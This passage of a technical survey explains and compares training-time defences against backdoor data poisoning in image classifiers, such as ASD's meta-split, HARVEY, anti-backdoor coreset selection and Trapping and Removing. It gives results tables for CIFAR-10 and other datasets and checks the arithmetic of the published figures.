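After 90 epochs the model was still slightly less accurate than a normally trained one. Gao and colleagues plotted the losses for BadNets to find out why. As intended, most clean samples had a loss near zero and the poisoned samples had a high loss, but so did some clean samples, which they call clean hard samples. A truck photographed from an odd angle might be one.

No threshold on the loss can separate these samples from poison that the model has not learned. ASD could leave them all in the suspect pool, as DBD does, but that removes labels where they are most useful. Replacing a label with the model's own prediction does little harm when the model already classifies the image correctly, but if it classifies the truck as a ship, MixMatch trains it on that wrong prediction.

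The loss is high for different reasons, though. The hard truck has few features that make its label easy to learn. The poisoned truck has the patch, which would make its label very easy to learn, but the model has not learned to use it because its training excluded the attacker's labels. Gao and colleagues reasoned that brief ordinary training would reveal this difference.

### The meta-split

In each epoch from 90 to 120, ASD sorts the data in the following way.

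1. It computes the loss of every sample under the current model.
2. It copies the model and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole data set, with all the given labels.
3. It computes every loss again under the copy and subtracts: fall = loss under the model − loss under the copy.
4. It puts the half of the samples whose loss fell least into the clean pool, and throws the copy away.
5. It trains the real model on the new pools.

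Gao and colleagues call this the meta-split, after meta-learning, where a program often makes a trial update to a model and judges the update by its result. The copy, which they call the virtual model, may well acquire the backdoor, but this does no harm because the method uses only its losses. In their test with BadNets, one epoch reduced the loss on poisoned samples to about zero, while the loss on clean hard samples fell much less.

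The table shows the rule applied to invented samples. The losses are symmetric cross-entropy with the constants given for DBD, so loss = 0.1 × (−ln p) + 11.5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label.

| Sample | p under the model | p under the copy | Loss before | Loss after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy clean truck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard clean truck, slightly improved | 0.02 | 0.10 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
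| Hard clean truck, made worse | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10.6 | 11.5 | −0.9 |
| Truck with patch, labelled "bird" | 0.01 | 0.99 | 11.8 | 0.1 | 11.7 |

Sorting by loss would keep the easy truck and reject the other three, whose losses are between 10.6 and 11.8. Sorting by how far the loss falls separates the patched truck from the rest by a wide margin.

The meta-split treats the two hard trucks differently, however. A sample's loss cannot fall by more than its current value, so every picture the model already fits well has a fall close to zero or below it. By epoch 90, this describes most of CIFAR-10. The meta-split selects the 25,000 samples with the smallest falls, so a hard truck with a fall of 1.1 may be left out. The hard truck whose loss rose in the copy is selected before all of these. Losses can rise because one epoch with a fairly large learning rate disturbs the copy, and Gao and colleagues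 plot the falls on a scale from −10 to 10. The meta-split therefore probably recovers some of the hard samples in each epoch and a different selection in the next.

Two kinds of poisoned sample would also pass the test. If the model has already learned the trigger, the patched truck starts with a loss of 0.1, which can hardly fall further. If the copy learns the trigger slowly, so that p rises only from 0.01 to 0.05, the loss falls by 0.6, less than for the first hard truck. The meta-split therefore needs a backdoor that the model has not learned in 90 epochs but that the copy can learn in one. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, which classes ASD among the defences that assume the model learns the backdoor early, argues that this assumption fails for small triggers, low poison rates and data with cover samples.

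The published descriptions differ on how the copy learns. According to the paper, ASD uses the Adam optimiser and changes only the last three layers. According to the *Appendix*, it uses plain stochastic gradient descent and changes the final layer and half of the layers of the feature extractor. Both give a learning rate of 0.015, which is much more drastic for Adam than for gradient descent. Anyone reimplementing the method from the text should check the code. How much the copy learns affects the result. When Gao and colleagues trained it for more than one epoch, it began to fit other samples in addition to the poison, which lowered clean accuracy.

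They also added the meta-split to DBD. Against BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, the combination reached more than 91% clean accuracy with an attack success rate below 4%, and took much less time than DBD alone.

### Results against six attacks

Gao and colleagues compared ASD with ABL, DBD and two methods that repair a model after training, using six attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, Refool and the label-consistent attack. They poisoned 5% of the training data, except in the label-consistent attack, which altered a quarter of the target class, or 2.5% of the whole set on CIFAR-10. With ASD, the attack success rate averaged 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.3% on traffic signs and on a 30-class subset of ImageNet.

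It did not fail completely in any of the tests against Blend and the input-aware attack where DBD did. Gao and colleagues based their published code mainly on DBD's, so a faulty reimplementation is a less likely reason for DBD's failures.

On CIFAR-10, ASD's clean accuracy was between 93.1% and 93.7% for all six attacks. Its advantage over ABL was largest where ABL could stop the attack only by losing accuracy. Against WaNet, both defences reduced attack success to about 2%, but Gao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 84.1% for ABL and 93.1% for ASD.

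They repeated the comparison on 9,000 photographs of 30 people's faces, with a different network. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 19.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Blend | 99.9% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 74.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Input-aware | 99.6% | 59.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Refool | 98.3% | 51.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
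| Label-consistent | 98.9% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.4% | 91.3% | 90.6% | 91.4% |

Gao and colleagues found ABL sensitive to its loss threshold, so for each attack they tried six values from 0 to 0.5 and reported the best result. They ran DBD with its default settings and ASD with one set of values for all attacks on a data set, though a few of those values changed between data sets. A real defender cannot tune a threshold against an unknown attack and should expect worse results from ABL than these. Even with this tuning, ABL failed against most attacks on the face data.

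On CIFAR-10, ASD was not very sensitive to how the attacker set up the poison. For BadNets, Blend and WaNet at poison rates from 1% to 20%, the attack success rate never exceeded 3.9%. Each attack's success rate was highest, or tied for highest, at 1% poison, which fits the general finding that models learn rare poison more slowly. The label-consistent attack with 300 poisoned images, 0.6% of the training set, succeeded 3.1% of the time. An attack with ten target labels, which relabels each class as the next one, succeeded 3.6% of the time.

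Gao and colleagues also report the most poison that entered the clean pool at any point in training. For ASD, this "split rate" was 1.2% with WaNet and 1.1% with the input-aware attack, compared with 9.2% for DBD with the input-aware attack. They don't say whether the percentages are shares of the pool or of the poison. ASD's 1.2% would mean 300 poisoned images in the first case and 30 in the second. DBD's 9.2% makes most sense as a share of the pool, because that would be 2,300 of the 2,500 poisoned images, and the attack succeeded every time. But the 33.2% reported for ABL with WaNet fits neither reading. ABL isolates only 500 images, so at least 80% of the poison must remain in the rest of the data, where it makes up at most 5%.

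### Training time

ASD trains much faster than DBD but slower than ABL. The table gives training times in seconds on CIFAR-10, from the original comparison and from *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Measured by | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3,200 | 45,850 | 9,990 |
| Xu, Yang and colleagues | 2,166 | 26,971 | 7,293 |

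In the original comparison, ABL took under an hour, DBD almost 13 hours and ASD nearly three hours. The gap between DBD and ASD depends partly on how long DBD's features are trained without labels. Gao and colleagues trained them for 1,000 epochs, whereas DBD's inventors described 100. DBD would probably still be slower than ASD without that stage. In the second set of measurements, the part of DBD after the first split took 9,299 seconds, more than the whole of ASD.

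In that second set, training with no defence took 997 seconds, and ASD took about seven times as long.

### A slow start and clean seeds

ASD fails without its first stage, or if the clean pool grows too fast during that stage. This is probably because a model that has seen only a few labels can't yet rank samples reliably, so many poisoned images would enter the clean pool and keep the attacker's label. Once the model has learned the trigger from them, the second stage keeps them because their loss is low, and the meta-split keeps them because their loss can't fall much further.

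The seeds carry the same risk. Gao and colleagues put poisoned images among them, and when four of the 100 seeds were poisoned, the defence failed against two of the four attacks they tried. Poisoned samples all have the target label, so if each class still has ten seeds, four of the target class's ten carry the trigger.

A defender who picks ten images with the target label at random, without inspecting them, could easily include four or more poisoned ones. After a dirty-label attack at a rate of 5%, a third of the CIFAR-10 images with that label are poisoned, and the probability is about 44%. Someone who looks at the ten images will notice a truck labelled "bird". When the label-consistent attack poisons a quarter of the target class, the probability is about 22%, but every label is correct, so the defender would have to spot the patch itself.

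Gao and colleagues offer a variant for defenders who have no verified images of their own. It takes the seeds from another, well-known data set and transfers what the model learns from them. The defender no longer has to find clean images in the suspect data, but has to trust the other data set.

### Tests by other groups

Two later papers ran ASD on CIFAR-10 alongside their own new defences. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) averaged five runs per attack. Both papers used a poison rate of 5% for attacks that change labels, and poisoned half of the target class for attacks that do not. The table gives the attack success rates after ASD was applied.

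| Attack | Gao and colleagues | Zhao and Wressnegger | Xu, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Blend | 1.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| WaNet | 1.7% | 17.3% | 8.8% |
| Input-aware | 1.3% | 2.3% | 19.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.9% | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| SSBA (a different faint pattern for each picture) | 2.1% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| Low-frequency (a smooth pattern) | – | 5.7% | – |
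| Adaptive Blend (partial triggers and cover samples) | – | 34.8% | – |
| BPP (fewer colours) | – | – | 99.4% |
| SIG | – | – | 99.5% |
| CTRL (a faint pattern, labels correct) | – | – | 89.3% |
| FLIP (only labels changed) | – | – | 62.2% |
| GCB (pictures unchanged) | – | – | 100% |

On the first six attacks, which all three groups tested, the average attack success rates are 1.5%, 5.0% and 8.8%. The two outside groups got weaker results than ASD's inventors, but ASD still removed most of the backdoor. Results were least predictable for WaNet, whose success rate had a standard deviation of 21 points across Zhao and Wressnegger's runs.

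ASD's averages, 8.8% over eight attacks and 45.7% over eleven, differ mainly because the groups chose different attacks. In the first comparison, ASD did much better than ABL (25.6%) and DBD (28.7%), and its clean accuracy of 93.2% was well above ABL's 88.6%. Zhao and Wressnegger credit the clean seeds with making the split more reliable, though their new defence did better without any. In the second comparison, ABL, DBD and ASD were almost level, at 43.7%, 42.7% and 45.7%. ABL stopped SIG and CTRL, which ASD did not, but did worse than ASD on WaNet and the input-aware attack.

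ASD fails on SIG because of how it fills its clean pool. An image of a bird with faint stripes and the label "bird" still looks like a bird, so a model trained on clean seeds gives it a low loss. The image enters the clean pool with its label in the first two stages, and the model can then learn the stripes. The label-consistent attack also leaves labels correct, but its distortion raises the loss on the poisoned samples, which may be why ASD kept most of them out.

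FLIP's samples probably get through at the meta-split instead. Xu, Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on the poisoned data still had a high loss on these samples early in training. Samples like these also have a high loss under a clean model, so sorting by loss should reject them, but their loss falls slowly when the copy trains on them, so the meta-split cannot tell them from clean hard samples.

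## Training a second model to recognise the poison

ASD's meta-split trains a throwaway copy of the model, which is useful because it learns the backdoor. Several later defences go further and train a second network to learn the backdoor well and the ordinary task badly, because such a network separates poisoned samples from clean ones better than one that has learned both. A network used only to sort the data is called a reference model.

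Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give a general argument for this approach in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. Most earlier detectors trained a model on the poisoned data in the usual way, then searched the model for traces of the attack. Those traces can be faint when there is little poison, and an attacker can suppress them. But the defender controls the training and can use it to widen the difference between poisoned and clean samples.

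### A reference for poison or for clean data

During the first 90 epochs, ASD's model serves as a reference for clean data. Poisoned samples and hard clean samples both have a high loss under this model.

A reference model for poison has learned little except that the trigger means "bird", so a low loss marks a sample as poisoned. Almost every clean truck, even one photographed from an odd angle, has a high loss under this model and goes into the clean pool. The mistakes occur among real birds, because a model trained mostly on pictures labelled "bird" tends to call them "bird" too.

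Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a reference model for poison is also easier to train than one for clean data, because the backdoor needs only one feature while the clean task needs many varied ones. The method still relies on fast fitting in two ways. The trigger has to be easy to learn, and the defender needs a starting set in which poison is more common than in the full dataset.

### Learning the poison in rounds

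HARVEY, the defence that Zhao and Wressnegger propose in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, builds a reference for poison in these steps.

1. It trains an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs. The half of the samples with the lowest reverse cross-entropy becomes the suspect pool, and the other half becomes the clean pool. It then discards the model.
2. It trains a new reference model for ten epochs on the suspect pool. The loss is ABL's threshold loss, with the threshold at 0.01 instead of 0.5, so the model can fit these samples almost completely.
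3. For one epoch, it unlearns the clean pool by raising the loss on every sample there that the reference model classifies as labelled.
4. It computes the loss of the whole data set and splits it again. The half of the new suspect pool with the lowest loss becomes the training set for the next round, topped up so that no class disappears. Steps 2 to 4 run 20 times.
5. The reference model from the first round sorts the final suspect pool once more, and samples with a high loss return to the clean pool.
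6. A fresh model trains normally on the clean pool, and HARVEY throws the rest away.

Suppose that 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are poisoned and that 4,500 of them are in the first suspect pool. Poison then makes up 18% of the pool, compared with 10% of the full dataset, so the reference model learns the trigger more firmly than an ordinary model would. If it flags 10,000 images, including nearly all the poison, the 5,000 with the lowest loss are probably mostly poisoned, and the next round starts from a set with a much higher share of poison.

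The unlearning in step 3 stops the reference model from learning the clean task. Without it, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 93% to between 81% and 88%, because HARVEY discarded more clean images. Step 5 is needed because the last reference model classifies most real birds as "bird" and therefore flags them. The model from the first round retains enough of the clean task to distinguish real birds from trucks with a patch. When Zhao and Wressnegger used the model from round nine instead, clean accuracy fell.

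In step 4, HARVEY splits at C/2, half the maximum of reverse cross-entropy. It therefore flags a sample when p, the probability that the reference model gives to the sample's label, is above 50%. (The published constants do not quite agree: a threshold of 4.6052 is half of C only if C is 9.21, whereas the stated settings give 11.5.)

Zhao and Wressnegger credit much of HARVEY's success to reverse cross-entropy. When they sorted by ordinary cross-entropy instead, clean accuracy dropped by 3.5 to 9.5 points. But they set the threshold for ordinary cross-entropy at 5.0, so any clean image ended up in the suspect pool if the model gave its label a probability above 0.7%. A threshold of 0.69 would have produced exactly the same split as HARVEY's. The experiment shows that a sensible threshold matters, and that is easier to find for a loss with a fixed maximum, but it does not show that reverse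 cross-entropy separates the samples better.

### HARVEY's results

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The poison rate was 10%, except for the label-consistent attack, where it was 5%. The false alarm rates were calculated from the published precision.

| Attack | HARVEY's detection rate | HARVEY's false alarm rate | Attack success, ABL | Attack success, DBD | Attack success, HARVEY |
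|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 8.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.6% |
| Trojan | 99.8% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Blend | 100% | 4.8% | 6.6% | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Label-consistent | 99.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 100% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 5.3% | 55.8% | 15.3% | 1.2% |

HARVEY's clean accuracy was between 93.1% and 94.0%, about the same as without a defence, while ABL's fell as low as 79.4%. DBD's false alarm rate is close to 50% by design. On Tiny ImageNet, where DBD put nearly all the poison into its clean pool, HARVEY detected at least 99% of it and no attack succeeded more than 0.5% of the time. HARVEY also worked with the small WideResNet-16-1 network, probably because even a small network can learn a trigger.

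On CIFAR-10, HARVEY took 0.95 hours, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training, 0.56 for ABL and 19.25 for DBD.

The original comparison left out ASD, but Zhao and Wressnegger later tested all four defences at a poison rate of 5%. The label-consistent attack again poisoned half of the target class. Each figure is the attack success rate averaged over five runs.

| Attack | ABL | DBD | ASD | HARVEY |
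|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 35.0% | 7.3% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Label-consistent | 1.5% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Input-aware | 3.1% | 99.8% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| WaNet | 60.0% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 1.8% |
| SSBA | 1.0% | 10.9% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Low-frequency | 41.4% | 96.7% | 5.7% | 39.6% |

ABL did worse against Blend than in the first comparison, perhaps partly because Zhao and Wressnegger now used a threshold of 0.5 throughout instead of picking the best of six for each attack, as they had before.

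They also ran the defences on clean data. HARVEY lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 60.9% on Tiny ImageNet. ABL lowered it to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and 37.5% on Tiny ImageNet. ABL's 11-point loss on CIFAR-10 is larger than the loss of less than one point its inventors reported, but smaller than the 33 points Xu and colleagues measured.

### When HARVEY starts from the wrong half

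HARVEY can recover from a poor first split because every round sorts the whole data set again. Once the reference model has learned the trigger from some poisoned samples, it recognises the others anywhere in the data set. However, HARVEY cannot recover if the first suspect pool contains too few poisoned samples for the reference model to learn the trigger. The reference model would then specialise in something else that the low-loss images share, such as one easy class, and HARVEY would discard that class and train the final model on the poisoned samples.

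The low-frequency attack may be such a case. Its success rate averaged 39.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 51 points, which is consistent with HARVEY failing completely in about two runs and succeeding in three. On traffic signs, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with hardly any variation. HARVEY also failed against adaptive Blend, an attack that uses cover samples. Zhao and Wressnegger did not publish the contents of the first suspect pool for these attacks, so the cause could also lie in a later step.

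In one test, the attacker tried to mislead the first split by replacing part of the clean data with copies of a single clean image, which a model fits about as easily as a trigger. HARVEY flagged more clean images and its clean accuracy fell to between 88% and 92%, but the attacks succeeded at most 2.6% of the time. The copies entered the suspect pool along with the poison and did not displace it.

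### Keeping the samples that stay uncertain

A coreset is a subset of the training data that is nearly as useful as the whole. People usually select one to save computing time, and a common method keeps the samples the model is uncertain about, because it has the most to learn from them. A model soon becomes certain about poisoned samples, so this method tends to leave them out even if nobody is looking for poison.

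Zhao and Wressnegger turned this observation into anti-backdoor coreset selection (ABCS). They first tried existing selection rules on CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack. Rules that measure uncertainty at a single epoch gave erratic results, and a coreset could contain almost no poison in one epoch and a lot in the next. Late in training, the model is certain about most clean samples too, and the gap nearly closes. ABCS therefore averages the uncertainty over many epochs:

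cumulative entropy = (1/T) Σ (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min).

The sum runs over T epochs, here 40. H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the sample, as in DLP, and H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies in the data set at that epoch. Scaling each epoch's entropies to between 0 and 1 gives early and late epochs equal weight. The values in this example are invented.

| Sample | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Average |
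|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned truck | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Easy clean truck | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Hard clean truck | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

At epoch 40, the poisoned truck and the easy clean truck have the same score, but the average still reflects how much sooner the model reached high confidence on the poisoned one.

Averaging alone did not remove all the poisoned samples for WaNet, so ABCS also limits how well the model fits clean data. After each epoch of ordinary training, it trains the model to be less confident on samples with above-average entropy. With ten classes, the target probability is 19% for the given label and 9% for each other class. ABL unlearns samples presumed to be poisoned. ABCS, like HARVEY, instead unlearns those presumed to be clean, so the model stays confident mainly on poisoned samples. A fixed target also avoids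 the runaway effect of gradient ascent.

After ten warm-up epochs, ABCS counts the samples whose entropy exceeds the average among correctly classified ones, and keeps that many. Under the Blend attack, this was about 54% of the data on CIFAR-10, 33% on traffic signs and 82% on Tiny ImageNet. ABCS then trains a new model on the samples with the highest cumulative entropy. It sets no quota per class, which avoids the problem ASD's quota caused when the target class was heavily poisoned.

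On the seven attacks in the last table, ABCS left attack success rates between 0.8% and 3.0%, with clean accuracy between 94.1% and 94.7%. The coreset contained no poison in several cases, and at most about 0.2%, or some 60 images, for WaNet and the low-frequency attack. Because the coreset is small, the whole procedure took between 0.75 and 1.25 times as long as ordinary training.

ABCS depends on fast fitting more directly than HARVEY does. It has no first split that could go wrong, and since it discards almost half of CIFAR-10, it does not need to sort every sample correctly. But it prioritises the samples that are hardest for a model to learn. If a model learns a trigger slowly, the poisoned samples stay uncertain for many epochs, and ABCS would rank them among the most valuable images. Zhao and Wressnegger found that even at a poison rate of 1%, a few more poisoned samples got into the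 coreset, although attack success stayed below 5%.

### A side branch that absorbs the backdoor

Zhu and colleagues built Trapping and Removing (TR) on their experiments with a shallow branch. TR trains the main network and a simple side branch together on all the samples, without sorting them. It steers the backdoor into the side branch and removes that branch at the end.

The side branch runs from the input straight to the classifier, which both branches share. It has one small block for each point at which the main network halves the resolution of the picture: two for WideResNet-16-1 and three for ResNet-18. Each block includes an attention map that lets it concentrate on one region, such as the corner with the patch. The model's prediction is a weighted sum,

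P = w × P(main) + (1 − w) × P(side),

where w = H(main) / (H(main) + H(side)) and H is again the entropy. The less certain branch gets the larger weight. If the side branch has picked up some easy clean pictures early on, the main branch therefore still gets a chance to learn them.

Under this rule, the main branch could also learn the trigger, so from the second epoch on TR adds four terms to the loss. Two of them push the branches towards different internal representations and different predictions for the same picture. For example, if the side branch predicts "bird" for the patched truck, the loss pushes the main branch to predict another class. The other two terms use class averages from the previous epoch. One keeps each branch away from what the other has learned, and the other keeps the side branch consistent with what it learned earlier.

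Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at a default poison rate of 10%. The ten attacks had an average success rate of 0.4% against TR, 20.5% against ASD, 21.2% against DBD and 28.2% against ABL. TR's clean accuracy averaged 93.4%, about one percentage point below that of the undefended models. With the smaller network, training with TR took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 without a defence and 8,858 with ASD.

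With TR, many attacks had a success rate of 0.00%, below the 1% or so expected from a model without a backdoor. In one example from the paper, the main branch classified a BadNets picture with near certainty as a class that was neither the target nor the true one. This suggests that TR, like ABL's unlearning, may teach the model only to avoid the target label.

In TR, the closest equivalent to a first split is the first epoch, when the side branch must learn the trigger before the main branch does. If it fails, the main branch can learn the backdoor, and removing the side branch does not help. Tests with WideResNet-16-1 showed that the size of the side branch strongly affects whether it learns the trigger first.

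| Side branch | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 0% | 81.7% | 86.3% |
| Two blocks (the default) | 0% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Two blocks without attention | 0% | 81.4% | 88.1% |
| Three blocks | 0% | 80.4% | 65.2% |

The figures are attack success rates. A side branch that is too weak does not capture a complicated trigger. Zhu and colleagues say the largest branch fails because it learns the trigger with such certainty that the weighting rule passes the poisoned samples to the main branch. They recommend matching the side branch to the main network and adjusting it for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success to guide the adjustment. TR also had to push the two predictions apart more strongly on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. Leaving out any of its four extra terms let WaNet and the input-aware attack through.

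### Correcting a rough first split

Chen, Wu and Zhou (2023), in *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense*, use fast fitting only to get started. Their method, PIPD, trains a model with ABL's threshold loss and takes the 1% of samples with the lowest loss as examples of poison and the 20% with the highest loss as examples of clean data. It then looks inside the model for channels, the network's individual feature detectors, that respond unusually strongly to the suspected poison:

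gap = highest response to a suspected sample − (mean + 3 × standard deviation of responses to clean samples).

PIPD adds up each sample's responses in the channels with the largest gaps and splits the data set into a high and a low group. It then adds the low group to the clean examples, which improves its estimate of normal responses, and repeats the search. At a poison rate of 20%, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time after one round of isolation but only 0.5% after two. The Blend attack took three rounds.

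To test what happens if the first split is wrong, Chen and colleagues replaced up to 80% of the suspected poison with clean images. PIPD still detected at least 99.7% of the poison in five attacks, with at most 0.6% false alarms. The formula helps to explain this, because it uses the highest response rather than the average. If clean pictures give a channel a mean response of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, one poisoned picture with a response of 4.0 is enough to produce a gap of 2.4. But even in the worst test, about 100 of the 500 suspected images were poisoned, and if none were, the method would have no trigger to look for.

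With a good first split, PIPD detected 99.95% of the poison on average, with a false alarm rate of 0.06%. ASD detected 94.7% with a false alarm rate of 47.7%, and ABL's loss ranking detected 90.6% with a rate of 1.1%. The ABL figures imply that Chen and colleagues used it to isolate about 5.5% of the data, far more than its usual 1%. PIPD then unlearns the flagged samples, but stops on each one once the model no longer gives it the attacker's label, which limits the damage to clean accuracy. In the later comparison by Zhu and colleagues, which included harder clean-label attacks, PIPD left an average attack success rate of 5.3%.

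### Models that stop early or learn from random labels

CBD trains its first model on the poisoned data for only a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor and little else. It then trains a second model to be as statistically independent of the first as possible. The method depends on the first model fitting the backdoor before clean features, so the stopping point is critical. If training stops too early, the first model may not have learned the trigger, and if it stops too late, the model has also learned clean features, which the second model then avoids. Zhao and Wressnegger tried three, five and eight epochs and kept the run with the best clean accuracy. At a poison rate of 5%, attack success on CIFAR-10 still ranged from 8% for the input-aware attack to 83% for SSBA. On clean traffic-sign data, which a model learns quickly, CBD cut accuracy from 98.4% to 80.5%.

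Victim-and-beneficiary training (VaB), an earlier method by three of TR's four inventors, uses a backdoored model to find suspicious samples and trains a clean model on the rest. It then adds the suspicious samples without their labels, as DBD does, so the more harmful mistake is again leaving a poisoned picture in the clean pool. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested VaB at a 5% poisoning rate, five of the seven attacks succeeded about 1% of the time on CIFAR-10, but the low-frequency attack succeeded 57% of the time. On traffic signs, the Blend attack succeeded 98% of the time.

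Confusion training, a method from Qi and colleagues, produces a model that fits most of the poison but fails to fit most clean samples. The defender takes a small set of verified clean images, between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, gives them random labels, and trains on them with a large weight alongside the suspect data. The random labels keep disrupting what the model learns about trucks and birds, but they don't disrupt the link between trigger and target label because none of the verified images contains the trigger. The model therefore doesn't have to learn the poison first, as long as it can learn it while the random labels hold back everything else. The method needs no initial split of the suspect data, but the verified set has to be clean. Triggered images in it would get random labels too, which would weaken the link that the method uses to find the poison.

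### A second opinion from outside

The CLIP-guided defence of Xu, Yang and colleagues uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, as its second model. CLIP was not trained on the suspect data set, so its output for a picture does not depend on how quickly a model fits the trigger. It can still classify the patched truck as a truck and give the label "bird" a low score. This should help most with attacks such as FLIP, whose mislabelled samples are slow to fit. It helps less with SIG, which leaves labels correct. To catch SIG samples, a defence also needs evidence from a model trained on the poisoned data.

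If CLIP recognises the categories poorly, as may happen with specialised images, correctly labelled samples will appear mislabelled. CLIP's own training data could also contain poison, although its predictions would match the false labels only if an attacker had planted a matching trigger in that data.

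## When very few samples are poisoned

Most tests of these defences poison 5% or 10% of the training data. At much lower rates, the model fits the poisoned samples more slowly, so they no longer have the lowest losses. In addition, a defence that isolates a fixed share of the data will isolate mostly clean samples at these rates, even if its ranking is perfect.

The limit on precision is plain arithmetic. When the poison rate is below the isolation rate,

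highest possible precision = poison rate / isolation rate.

If 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, the poison rate is 0.3%. Isolating 1% of the data then gives a precision of at most 30%, and isolating 5% gives at most 6%.

Isolating too many images and ranking them badly cause different problems. Suppose anti-backdoor learning (ABL) ranks the images perfectly and isolates 500, including all 150 poisoned images and 350 clean ones. Unlearning would probably still remove the backdoor, because no poisoned images remain in the rest of the data to maintain it, but the model would lose some accuracy on clean images. If the ranking fails, the poisoned images stay in the training set and the backdoor survives. A lower isolation rate keeps more clean images from being unlearned but doesn't improve the ranking.

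### Eight defences at two poison rates

*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* compares eight existing defences on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, at poison rates of 5% and 0.3%. ABL, PIPD, ASD and CBD all depend on fast fitting, VaB depends on it in part, and DBD and confusion training don't use it. EBD instead flags images whose internal representation changes most when they are cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. The paper also proposes its own defence, PGRL, which compares each image's features with those of ten verified clean images per class.

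The table covers only the simplest of the three attacks in the comparison, which adds a 6 by 6 pixel patch to the bottom right corner of an image and changes its label. The other two keep labels correct or add cover samples, which causes further difficulties. The table omits CBD because that method does not flag individual samples.

| Defence | Detection rate, 5% poison | Detection rate, 0.3% poison | False alarm rate, 5% poison | False alarm rate, 0.3% poison |
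|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 95% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| PIPD | 95% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ASD | 100% | 12% | 47% | 50% |
| VaB | 100% | 65% | 19% | 36% |
| DBD | 99% | 100% | 47% | 49% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 100% | 23% | 41% |
| EBD | 100% | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| PGRL | 99% | 100% | 2% | 3% |

The three defences at the top fail, and they are also the three that depend most directly on how fast the model fits each sample. VaB misses a third of the poisoned samples, and the other four defences still find all of them.

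### ABL's results as counts

In this comparison, ABL isolated 5% of the data, or 2,500 images. The next table compares its results with those of a perfect ranking and a random draw of the same size.

| | 5% poison | 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images in the training set | 2,500 | 150 |
| Poisoned images in ABL's isolated group | about 2,375 | 3 |
| Poisoned images with a perfect ranking | 2,500 | 150 |
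| Poisoned images in a random draw, on average | 125 | 7.5 |
| Clean images in ABL's isolated group | about 475 | about 2,500 |
| Clean images with a perfect ranking | 0 | 2,350 |

(The figure of 475 comes from a false alarm rate rounded to 1%. It is too high, since the isolated group has only 2,500 places, and the true number is probably closer to 125.)

At a 0.3% poisoning rate, even a perfect ranking would have isolated 2,350 clean images, so nearly all of ABL's false alarms come from the size of the isolated group. ABL missed poisoned images only because its ranking did no better than chance. The original isolation rate of 1% would not have caught more of them, because if the 2,500 images with the lowest loss include only three poisoned ones, the lowest 500 cannot include more.

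At this rate, after ten epochs of training, a randomly chosen poisoned image was still more likely than not to have a lower loss than a randomly chosen clean one, though the advantage was smaller than at 5%. ABL may have failed anyway because the poisoned images had lower losses than hard clean images but higher losses than the easiest ones. ABL looks only at the images with the lowest losses, which would then all be clean.

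The model also has far fewer chances to learn the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, it sees poisoned pictures 1,500 times in ten epochs, compared with 2,500 times in the first epoch alone at 5%. Isolating samples later would give the model more time to learn the trigger, but it would also keep learning clean pictures. ABL's loss threshold is supposed to limit that, so later isolation might help. Li and colleagues tested later isolation only with 10% poison, and the comparison isolated samples after 10 epochs, earlier than ABL's usual 20.

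### Why the other defences fail or survive

PIPD fails because it starts from the group of images that ABL isolates. It has been shown to recover when 80% of the suspected images are clean, but here 99.9% were. The model may also not have learned the trigger by then, in which case PIPD has no unusual channel to find.

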